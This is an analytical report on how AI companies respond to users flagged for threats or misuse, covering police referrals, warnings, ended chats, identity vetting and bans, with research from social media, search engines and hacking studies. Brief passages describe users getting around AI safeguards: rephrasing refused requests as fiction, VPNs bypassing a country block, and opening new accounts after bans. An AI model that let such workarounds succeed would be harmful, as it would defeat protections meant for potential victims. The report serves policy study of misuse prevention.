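On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. An Anthropic spokesperson described the case as the company's safeguards "working as intended". The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him when the newspaper published its story on September 4.

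About six weeks later, early on a Saturday, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

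These were easier decisions than the one OpenAI faced in June 2025. Each user had named a target and mentioned a weapon, so both cases would have met a strict threshold. Even so, more than three days passed between the message in San Francisco and the call to the police, and someone with a rifle and a serious plan could have carried out an attack that weekend. Brinsa does not say how much of the delay was spent waiting for a reviewer and how much was spent deciding what to do.

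It is also unclear whether either call prevented anything. The woman in Florida may have been days from an attack, or she may now face a criminal case for writing down thoughts she would never have acted on. Her arrest doesn't settle this, because deputies would have had reason to act on the threat either way. The man in San Francisco did not attack anyone, but he might not have done so even without the call.

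Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies list what the company may do without explaining who decides, how quickly, or what threshold they use. He does not object to the calls themselves. OpenAI has published more detail, including the steps it follows and the wording of its test for calling the police. An outsider still could not predict from either company's threshold how staff would handle a borderline case. About a dozen OpenAI employees disagreed about one such case even though they had the conversations in front of them.

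### What do the companies' numbers measure?

The April description of OpenAI's process gives no numbers, such as the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, the time they take or the share of appeals that succeed. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the police. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

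Figures on bans and referrals measure activity, as counts of flags do, but they can at least show whether staff respond. A rising number of bans could mean that more people are misusing the service, that the software has improved, that staff have become stricter, or that the same few people keep coming back. The ban on Van Rootselaar's first account would have raised the total by one.

The number of successful appeals doesn't show how often a company wrongly bans users, because many of those users may never appeal. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, 500 owners appeal and 25 win. Five percent of appeals succeeded, and the company reversed 0.25% of its bans. But if only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed, and all of them won, the company made 250 mistakes, or 2.5% of its bans. A low reversal rate can also mean that the people who hear appeals are reluctant to overrule their colleagues.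 Appeals also don't reveal dangerous accounts that reviewers wrongly cleared, because users appeal only when the company acts against them.

None of these numbers measures how much harm was prevented. If OpenAI went from 30 referrals a year to 300, that would be good evidence that it had changed its rule or was applying it differently. To judge whether the change had helped anyone, we would need to know what the police did with the additional 270 referrals.

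## Do warnings change what flagged users do?

Warnings change what some people do, but the effects are usually small and researchers have seldom shown that they last. In one experiment on Twitter, people warned that they could be suspended used about 10% less hateful language for a week, but the researchers found no effect after a month. Even a small effect may be useful, because sending a warning takes little effort and does little harm to someone flagged by mistake. The experiments took place on social media, search engines, a pornography site and computers set up for hackers to break into. Chatbots such as ChatGPT differ from all of these, so the results are only a rough guide to what their users would do.

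### How a warning could work

A warning can show users that someone has noticed them, state a rule they did not know, make a punishment more believable, or offer help when they are tempted. It also interrupts them, which may be enough to stop someone acting on impulse. Each of these mechanisms probably works better on some users than on others.

| What the warning does | Plausible for | Less plausible for |
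|---|---|---|
| Shows that someone has noticed | People who assumed nobody was looking | People who expected monitoring and hid their identity |
| States the rule | People who did not know it | People who knew it and broke it anyway |
| Makes a punishment believable | People who value their account or fear the police | People who can open another account in minutes |
| Offers help | People who want to stop | Groups that misuse the service for money |

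A determined user has already decided to break the rule, so a warning has to make breaking it seem riskier. Focused deterrence tries to do this with people involved in shootings, but the police can arrest those who ignore the message. An organized group, such as a fraud ring with dozens of accounts, may treat losing one account as routine. A warning could even help the group by revealing which messages the company detects.

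### Hateful and offensive posts on Twitter

The suspension experiment comes from *Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues. They looked for Twitter users who followed someone Twitter had just suspended and had used hateful words in at least 3% of their own recent tweets. They randomly assigned 4,327 of these users to receive one of six warnings or none. Each warning was a public tweet that mentioned the suspension and said the recipient could be suspended too.

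Before the experiment, about 7% of the average user's tweets contained hateful words. A warning lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points in the following week, which is the 10% relative drop. The researchers counted words from a fixed list, so a user who switched to insults not on the list would have appeared to improve.

The six warnings were meant to vary in how legitimate and credible the threat seemed and how much the user stood to lose. The most effective one acknowledged the user's right to self-expression before mentioning suspension. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) reports a 15 to 20% decline in hate speech from the politer messages. But in their planned comparisons of the stronger and weaker versions of each message, the researchers found no significant differences. The trial is therefore decent evidence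 for warning people, but only weak evidence that polite warnings work better.

The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter would have been more believable, since Twitter can suspend users. Yildirim and colleagues thought such a warning might work better for that reason, but they could not rule out that a message from a powerful company would make some users angrier.

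Twitter tested a different message on its users. When software judged that a reply someone was about to post was likely to be offensive, a prompt asked the user whether to send, edit or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) ran the trial while working for Twitter and report on it in *Reconsidering Tweets*. The trial covered 219,052 users over six weeks, and half of them, chosen at random, never saw the prompt.

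Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, while their total number of replies did not detectably change. They sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, edited 22% and canceled 9%. Encouragingly, people who often wrote offensive replies were about as likely to cancel or edit at their first prompt as people who did so once. But the effect weakened with repetition. Users canceled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one.

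The software was also unusually accurate. Human raters judged 95% of a sample of flagged replies to be toxic. If a chatbot provider flagged users for planned violence, a far smaller share of its flags would be correct, so most of its warnings would go to people who weren't planning any.

### Decoy websites

Some of the largest effects come from experiments on people who seemed to be looking for sexual material close to the legal limit. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) could not offer illegal images, so they used a fake site that claimed to have "barely legal" pornography. They advertised it on a real bodybuilding website they had built to attract young Australian men, and randomly assigned 419 people who clicked the advert to see one of four full-screen warnings or go straight to the fake site's entrance page.

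CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalog that rates crime-prevention programs, gives the results for the most direct legal warning, which said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Of the 99 people who saw it, 48% tried to enter the fake site, compared with 73% of the 100 who saw no warning. In a second trial, the site offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual pictures of a woman. Warning them that it was a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18 reduced the share who tried to enter from 60% to 43%.

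CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", but the trials were small. In the first, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percentage points. People who saw a warning also had to click past an extra screen, so the interruption may have caused part of the effect. The researchers measured only whether each person tried to enter that site on that occasion, so they couldn't tell whether people who turned back then searched elsewhere.

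### Searches for child sexual abuse material

Pornhub, Google and a dark-web search engine have shown warnings to people whose searches suggested they wanted child sexual abuse material. Studies of these warnings are much larger and cover real behavior, but only one assigned any messages at random.

Pornhub began showing a warning in the United Kingdom in early 2021 and added a chatbot called reThink in March 2022. The chatbot gave scripted answers and directed people to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. A session included everything a browser did on the site until its tracking cookie disappeared, which could take months.

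That figure isn't a success rate, because some of the search terms were ambiguous and many people might have made only one such search without any warning. The study had no data from before the warning began and no group that went without it. Suspicious searches fell over the project, and they were about 8% less common in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, than in July 2023, when it was off for most of the month. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, so the chatbot may not explain the difference.

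Very few people took up the offer of help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, and people clicked through to Stop It Now 490 times, or roughly once in every 5,700 displays. Referrals also fell as the project went on.

The evidence from Google is better. In February 2025 the company replaced a notice that mainly explained how to report child sexual abuse material with one that stressed the consequences of looking for it and linked to therapeutic services. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that received the new notice with five that had never had a notice. The researchers subtracted the change in the five from the change in the nine. Their main analysis used about 1.07 million search sessions.

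The new notice lowered the share of sessions with another such search by 3.8 percentage points. It replaced an earlier notice, so adding one where there was none might have a larger effect. The researchers followed the countries for 14 weeks after the change, but they looked for repeat searches only within the same session, which lasts a day at most, so they could not tell whether a person searched again the next week. News events in two of the comparison countries also distorted the figures for about two weeks, and the researchers had to drop one of their two checks because the groups had not followed similar trends before the change.

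People clicked on a source of help in 0.73% of sessions in the nine countries. In the UK, where the old notice already had a help button, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after.

The dark-web study, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), tested the wording of warnings directly, working with Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the anonymous Tor network. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning with a link to a self-help program. On seven days in autumn 2025, it randomly chose one of nine messages for each warning, displaying 162,873 warnings in all.

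About 12% of the neutral messages led to a click on a source of help, and all eight of the other messages had higher rates. The most effective message, which said that searching for such images adds to the harm done to children, had a rate of about 20%. Over the 70-day campaign, the overall rate was 15.67%, up from 8.73% in the previous 70 days, though part of that rise probably came from a simpler page layout.

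The new messages did not detectably reduce banned searches. The best estimate was an 8% fall in the odds that a search would contain a banned term, but the interval ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. Ahmia does not track individuals, so the researchers could not see whether people who clicked for help searched less afterwards. Clicks are an optimistic proxy for changed behavior, since many people who open a self-help page probably close it again.

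### Hackers and people who hire them

Warnings have been less effective against hacking. Hacking is closer to AI misuse, because many hackers are technically skilled and expect someone to be looking for them.

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for hackers to break into. Some displayed a banner saying that unauthorized use was prohibited, the system recorded all activity, and the police might receive the evidence. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 86 computers and then 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or return less often. In another trial, with 660 compromised computers, a shorter surveillance message did not stop intruders from entering commands or returning. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

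Warnings may work better on intruders with fewer privileges. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) reports that a warning banner reduced harmful commands from intruders who had broken into ordinary accounts, but not from those with administrator privileges. This fits the idea that warnings work better on people who feel less in control, although the trial found no clear effect across all intruders.

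Critics have pointed out that the researchers in these experiments could not tell human intruders from automated programs, which a warning cannot deter. The banners may therefore work better on people than the averages suggest. AI providers have a similar problem with software-operated accounts, where a warning may never reach a person.

British police tried to reach people before they paid for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. "Booter" services sell these attacks for as little as $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues describe how the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018. People in the UK who searched for terms related to booters saw an advert explaining that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks in the UK stopped growing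 for seven or eight months, and the researchers thought the adverts might have dissuaded new customers.

That result came from one country, and a replication did not clearly support it. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) studied seven later campaigns in six European countries, using six similar countries for comparison and data on about two million attacks. The effects were mixed, and they concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term.

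The replication could have missed a real effect because its data recorded where the victims were, not where the attackers were. In records from one booter service, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If that was typical, adverts that cut Dutch customers' attacks by a fifth would have reduced attacks on the Netherlands by only about a tenth. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early for an alleged breach of its advertising rules. Based on the two studies, adverts may put off some first-time buyers, but a police force or an AI company should not count on it.

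### The warnings OpenAI announced in November 2026

OpenAI has begun to use warnings for one of the most serious kinds of misuse. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, published on November 16, 2026, reports that ChatGPT may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material. OpenAI may then suspend them temporarily, and may permanently remove the accounts of people who keep breaking the rule. The article reports no results, and a few weeks would be too short to show whether the warnings have a lasting effect.

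The Google and Pornhub studies are the closest precedents, and they give OpenAI some reason to expect fewer repeat requests. Unlike the researchers who warned Twitter users, OpenAI can carry out its threat. It can also count repeat requests from the same account over months, which Google's researchers could not do.

But the effect could also be smaller than in the decoy trials. In those trials, people who saw no warning met no resistance until they tried to enter the site. ChatGPT is supposed to refuse these requests even without a warning, and users already learn from a refusal that they have asked for something forbidden, so an explicit warning may add less. A chatbot user can also rephrase a request in the same conversation, perhaps as fiction, and find out within seconds whether the new version works.

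A warning also cannot replace the company's other duties. Umbach and colleagues note that US law requires online services to report apparent abuse material to a national clearinghouse.

### What should a warning say?

No single wording has worked best everywhere. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that in a decoy trial, messages about illegality deterred the most people, while messages about harm had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. On Ahmia, a message about harm to children produced the most clicks for help. One reason for the difference may be that people on Tor have little fear of being traced. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the decoy trial tested whether people would turn away from a site and the Ahmia study tested whether they would seek help.

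People are also poor judges of which message will work. In an earlier survey, participants expected messages about self-control and distress to do the most to encourage people to seek help, but on Ahmia the distress messages did worst of the eight. A company that chooses its wording by asking a panel of users, or its own staff, could easily pick a weak message.

It is sensible to add an offer of help to a warning. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, describes a decoy trial with 474 young men that compared warnings about the law with messages about confidential therapy. Both kinds of message turned away similar shares of people. Offering help therefore need not weaken a warning, and it gives people who want to stop a way to get support. It probably matters much less to people running a fraud, because they have no urge to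 overcome.

The argument for specific warnings rests more on common sense than on trials. The successful decoy messages named a possible crime or the risk of arrest, but nobody compared them with vaguer versions of the same threat. It still seems reasonable to tell users which rule the company thinks they broke, what will happen if they break it again and how to object if the company has made a mistake, because innocent users, such as a novelist, need that information most.

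Repetition weakens a message, as the Twitter prompts showed. After the first or second warning, a provider would probably do better to change its response than to repeat the same text.

### Can a warning teach people to hide?

The main danger of warnings is that a determined user learns what the company can see and works around it. Criminologists call it "restrictive deterrence" when offenders respond to a threat by continuing more carefully. The shorter visits in the hacking experiment might be an example. An intruder who leaves sooner may do less damage, or may just have become harder to catch.

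In the Twitter trial, Katsaros and colleagues read 100 of the replies that users had edited after a prompt. Users had made 37 of them less offensive, but in 18 they had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If that sample was typical, disguised replies could explain at most about a fifth of the measured fall in offensive replies, even if the software missed all of them.

The later behavior is harder to interpret. Over the six weeks, 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a fifth reply that the software flagged. Some had presumably become more polite, but others may have learned to disguise the words before pressing send, so that the software missed them. Pornhub's figures are ambiguous too. People whose first action was a suspicious search went on to make 80% fewer searches than other users who triggered a warning, but they watched about as many videos. Scanlan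 and colleagues suggest they may have switched to browsing by category.

Hiding matters most when the company has a stronger response available, because a user who hides can escape that as well. If hidden users are beyond reach and the warning doesn't otherwise change how well the stronger response works, then a warning helps only when:

> **share who stop / (share who stop + share who hide) > share the stronger response would have stopped**

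Suppose a ban or a visit would stop half of 100 misusers. If the company warns them first, 10 stop and 10 hide, and the stronger response then stops half of the remaining 80. The total is 50 either way, so the warning gains nothing. If the stronger response worked on only one in ten, warning first would stop 18 people instead of 10.

A provider can reduce the risk by naming the rule without quoting the phrase or pattern that triggered the flag, and by continuing to monitor the account. Withholding that detail may frustrate innocent users who want to know exactly why they were flagged, which is another reason to let them appeal to a person.

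How many people respond to a warning by hiding what they do will depend heavily on who they are. On Twitter, users canceled or toned down about 17% of prompted replies and disguised about 4%. That is a good ratio, but the group was made up largely of people who had lost their temper. A fraud ring testing a detector would probably have a much worse one.

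## Do friction, suspensions and bans stop misuse or move it?

Removing people from an online service usually reduces harmful activity there, but some of it moves elsewhere. In December 2022, police seized about half of the attack-for-hire websites then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. AI companies can also add friction, making misuse slower or harder without removing the user. Most of these measures are so new that there is hardly any evidence about how users react.

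### What each measure takes from the user

This table lists measures roughly from mildest to most severe. A determined person can get around most of them, and their value depends on how much time, money or quality that person loses by doing so.

| Measure | What the user loses | How easily the user can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answers | Details the chatbot would otherwise give | Easily, if a search engine or another chatbot provides them |
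| Ended chat | The conversation and its context | Very easily, by starting another chat |
| Temporary pause | The whole service for a while | Easily, by waiting or using another chatbot |
| Identity check for sensitive uses | Anonymity, or the capability itself if they fail the check | With difficulty, if few services offer that capability |
| Feature limits | Particular tools, such as image generation | Depends on whether a rival's tools are as good |
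| Ban | The account, its history and anything they paid for | Easily for everyday tasks, less so for the most advanced ones |

A ban can be easier to get around than a milder restriction. A banned user who wants help writing threats can find another chatbot in minutes, while someone who keeps their account but can't get help with advanced hacking may find no good substitute.

The severity of the response matters most for people flagged by mistake, who will usually outnumber the dangerous ones. A novelist loses very little from a vague answer about a weapon but could lose months of work from a ban.

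### Carrying warning signs from one chat to the next

ChatGPT can't connect a harmless-looking question with threats in an earlier chat unless something carries the context over. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries" meant to do this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. With such a note, ChatGPT can refuse to give risky details, try to calm the user or suggest something safer.

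The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI introduced them along with changes to ChatGPT's training, and tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations. It reported these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Risk spread across conversations | 39% | 52% |

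The gains in the first row presumably come from the training, since a single conversation has no earlier chat to summarize. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the 50% is relative, ChatGPT previously gave the safe response in at most two-thirds of those tests, since a higher rate could not rise by half. If it means percentage points, the starting rate was at most half. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

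These tests measured what the model wrote, and no one in them was planning to hurt anyone. They are evidence that ChatGPT delivers the response to a flag more often, but they don't show whether this prevents harm, because they didn't measure what real users did next. A user who gets a cautious answer might calm down, or might put the same question to a search engine.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note, such as one that records a thriller plot as a real plan, could affect an innocent person's later chats. In everyday conversations, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for most users, but the average would barely reflect a problem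 that affected only the few with a wrong note.

### Ended chats and paused accounts

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company said the safeguards would start rolling out within weeks.

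Other parts of the announcement restrict ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the information is available elsewhere online. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without warning signs.

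Ending a chat barely inconveniences the user, so it probably works mainly by interrupting them. That could help with people acting on impulse, as the prompts on Twitter did with some angry users. Ending chats should also work better with safety summaries, because without them a user could open a new chat with a clean record. But some of the people cut off will be in distress, and ChatGPT can't calm them or point them to help once the chat is over.

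A pause lasts longer and may give a crisis time to pass. It also gives the user a reason to try another chatbot, and someone who likes the replacement may not come back.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge these measures. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs or say how many chats it had ended or accounts it had paused. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 that will cover how well its safeguards work. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing the number of chats ended automatically.

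### Checking who is asking

A security engineer and a criminal can ask the same question about a software flaw. Knowing who they are might help tell them apart where better analysis of the text may not. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reserve some cybersecurity and biology capabilities for users they have vetted. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards in both fields, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

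With vetting, everyone starts without the capability, so the company doesn't have to notice misuse before it acts. A person with bad intentions has to give a name, which many will not want to do, or get access through someone who has passed the check. Vetting also burdens legitimate users, particularly independent researchers with no institution to support them.

OpenAI's age checks work similarly. Its software predicts which users are under 18 and gives them a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Adults can have the restrictions lifted by confirming their age through an outside company, Persona. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not published how many adults the software misclassifies.

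### When Facebook removed the leaders of hate groups

There is much more evidence about removal, nearly all of it from other kinds of service. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organization at once. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had daily records of what individual users viewed and posted. They followed 26,359 people who had engaged with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts in the previous month. Because the removals happened on different dates, the researchers could compare the audiences of organizations that had just lost their core members with the audiences of organizations that had not yet lost theirs.

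After Facebook removed the leaders, people in their audience saw nearly half a hateful post fewer per day, a fall of roughly 10% from about 4.9. They also saw less hateful content from people Facebook had not removed, so the loss of the leaders' own posts doesn't fully explain the fall. On average, they wrote slightly less hateful content too, though it made up the same share of what they wrote.

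Among the quarter of the audience that had viewed the organization's posts most, people at first saw and posted more hateful content than before. Within two months, this backlash had ended and they too were below their earlier levels.

The researchers could not see what anyone did outside Facebook. They argue that if the organizations had kept influencing these people through other sites, the people would have kept posting hateful content on Facebook. The argument is reasonable, but it is indirect evidence.

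The study measured the effect on the audience, not on the people Facebook removed. A chatbot user planning a fraud or an attack usually has no audience inside the chatbot, so an AI company can't expect the same benefit from banning them.

### Fewer posts, but more extreme ones?

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that left Reddit, a large discussion site. One supported Donald Trump, and the other was for "incels", men who believe their looks condemn them to rejection. Reddit stopped most members of the Trump community from posting and banned the incel community, and each moved to its own website. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

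Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The people who remained posted more often per head, but they had also been unusually active on Reddit, so the higher rate doesn't show that the bans energized them. When the researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites, they found that the typical user had cut back.

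A community can become more extreme on average when it moves, even if no member's views change. If it has 90 mild members and 10 extreme ones, and 80 of the mild ones don't move, the extreme share rises from 10% to 50%. The matched usernames show whether the same people changed. Among 8,651 matched users in the Trump community, the share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by about 32%. Among matched users in the incel community, it rose by about 10%, which could have been due to chance.

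In one community, the people who moved became more toxic. They may have become more radical, or they may have written things that Reddit's moderators would have removed. If the 32% rise applied to everyone who moved, the community would still have produced about 40% fewer toxic posts in total (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.59 of the earlier number). That would be an improvement for the people those posts attacked, but it is less reassuring if the main worry is that one embittered member will commit violence. The researchers say the link between such measures and real-world harm is still unclear.

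The study followed each community to only one new site, so it missed anyone who went somewhere else. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* by using people's browsing records across many sites. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline for about six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, grew in that time. The increase almost exactly offset the fall on Parler, according to the summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*.

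The results differ partly because Parler's users could switch to similar networks that were already running, whereas the Reddit communities had to persuade their members to follow them to a new website. Removing individuals may work even better. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to the banned influencers fell across the internet as a whole.

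Casual participants are the most likely to give up. After a campaign to force one harassment forum offline, its activity fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed, according to HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli also found in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (2023) that people banned from Twitter were more likely than other users to stay on Gettr, a rival network. A company that bans people for planning violence is worried mainly about the small number of committed users, so total activity could fall sharply while most of its problem remains.

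### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses from 48 booters, the same kind of service that British police had warned people about in their Google adverts. Vu and colleagues, who had already been watching the market for months, found that 25 of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours.

In May 2023, police seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 services, nine of which had already lost an address in December. This time all 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The operators seem to have learned from the first round. The nine repeat targets typically had a new address working within an hour of registering it, compared with eight hours for the services that came back in December.

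Even a little friction put off a lot of visitors. Most of the services that returned in December had a new address very similar to the old one, but the new addresses drew 80 to 90% less traffic. The number of attacks still recovered, probably because customers found other services, so counting only visits might have made the operation look like a great success. The two biggest booters, responsible for more than half of the attacks that such services reported, survived both rounds, and new ones opened.

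The size of the first fall is also uncertain, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant dip in December 2021, when there was no takedown. But the operation may have had slower effects that would not show up in attack counts. Some operators quit, and people on a popular hacking forum became less likely to think booters were legal.

### Where can a banned chatbot user go?

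Someone who wants to knock a website offline has little reason to care who supplies the tool, and the same is true of many people who misuse chatbots. The booter study is therefore probably a better guide to AI bans than the studies of online communities, whose members lose friends and an audience when they move. But a lonely user who has confided in one chatbot for months may feel its loss much more than a fraudster would.

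The simplest way for a banned user to return is to open another account with the same company, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with ChatGPT. Better detection of returning users would help, but it can also wrongly flag relatives and housemates who share a banned user's device or internet connection.

A user can also move to a rival company, where staff see a new customer with no history. They don't have the evidence from the old account, including any safety summaries. Thomas and Wahedi note that many social media companies share data after they remove hate or terrorist groups, which makes it harder for the groups to re-form elsewhere. AI companies could do something similar for the most serious cases. But if they shared ordinary flags, one company's mistake could cause all the others to flag an innocent person.

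The last option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. There is no account to ban, and the developer can't monitor what people do with their own copies. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can set its own rules.

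How much a ban hinders someone depends on whether other models can do what they need. Chatbots have been able to write convincing scam messages for years, so a ban does little to stop a fraudster who is willing to switch. For someone looking for unknown flaws in widely used software, the newest models may be much better, and a three-month delay could give defenders time to fix the flaws first. The case for restricting advanced capabilities is therefore stronger than the case for bans over everyday misuse, but the benefit lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

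Some banned users will neither return nor switch to another service. Booters lost traffic when they changed web addresses, which suggests that many people give up, or at least pause, at quite small obstacles. AI companies may have some idea how many banned users return, but they can't see how many go to a competitor.

### The Russian and Iranian influence accounts

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, that were running covert political campaigns. OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from Russia. The Russian group got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026).

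The Russian group ran a front organization in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently did not know who they worked for, and that much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, but they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

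Organized groups like these can recover from a ban more easily than most individuals. The Russians lost a writing tool but still had the center, its staff and its contacts, and they could use any competent chatbot to write the next report. A ban may do more damage to an operation that depends on AI for its output. In another Russian campaign, which promoted the website of a supposed think tank, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to generate social media posts, according to OpenAI. Those operators could still switch to a different model.

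Publicity may have hurt the October operations more than the bans did. Once OpenAI named the center, journalists and officials had a reason to distrust it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI's investigators found that stories planted in established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Editors can respond by checking unfamiliar contributors more carefully.

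### What the provider loses when it bans someone

OpenAI knew so much about the Russian operation because its members kept describing their work to ChatGPT, and the ban cut off that information. If it bans a user whose plan is still vague, the company also loses the chance to offer help or call the police later.

Police have sometimes kept a criminal service running to watch its users. When they shut down AlphaBay, an online black market, many of its users moved to another, Hansa, without knowing Dutch police were monitoring its server. Vu and colleagues note that such operations raise questions about entrapment and about harm the police may cause.

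The main objection to leaving an account open to learn from it is that the account may help someone do harm. If a chatbot is forging documents or improving a weapon, the chatbot's owner can't justify that help by saying staff are learning from it. Overloaded reviewers may also read later messages after the chance to act has passed. A user who suspects they are being watched can save their most revealing questions for another service.

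A provider can also keep an account open while refusing anything that would help with the user's plan. If it gives cautious answers or ends individual chats, it can still see some of what the user does next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban would lead 10 of 100 dangerous users to abandon their plans, and the company would never hear from the other 90. If it kept all 100 on restricted access, perhaps 30 would later reveal that an attack was close, and the police might stop a third of those, which is also 10. The ban is better if the restricted chatbot still gives useful help or staff miss the later messages, while restricted access is better if most banned users would switch to a rival.

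The balance also depends on how much the company can see. Some business customers require OpenAI to retain none of their data, which makes slow patterns of abuse hard to spot. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a planned system in which software would analyze this data without letting staff read it, then keep only narrow signals of abuse. Unless a system like that works, keeping such a customer in order to monitor it makes little sense.

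Banning the operators of the influence campaigns was probably right. OpenAI already had enough evidence to describe both operations in public and had shared information with the authorities, so it had less to gain by watching longer. Without a ban, the operators could have kept using ChatGPT to produce forgeries. The choice is harder with a lone user who talks about violence but has no clear plan. That user's later messages may be the most important evidence anyone gets, and a ban makes it likely that another company will receive them, or that nobody will.

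## When should a flagged case go to someone outside the company?

A company should refer a flagged case when the recipient's chance of preventing the harm is high enough to outweigh the damage a mistaken referral would do. If the recipient would probably stop an attack, even a 1% chance of one may justify a referral. There is no reason to refer a case to someone who will do nothing about it, however likely the attack is. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it has published very little about what happened next.

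### What OpenAI tells police, parents and friends

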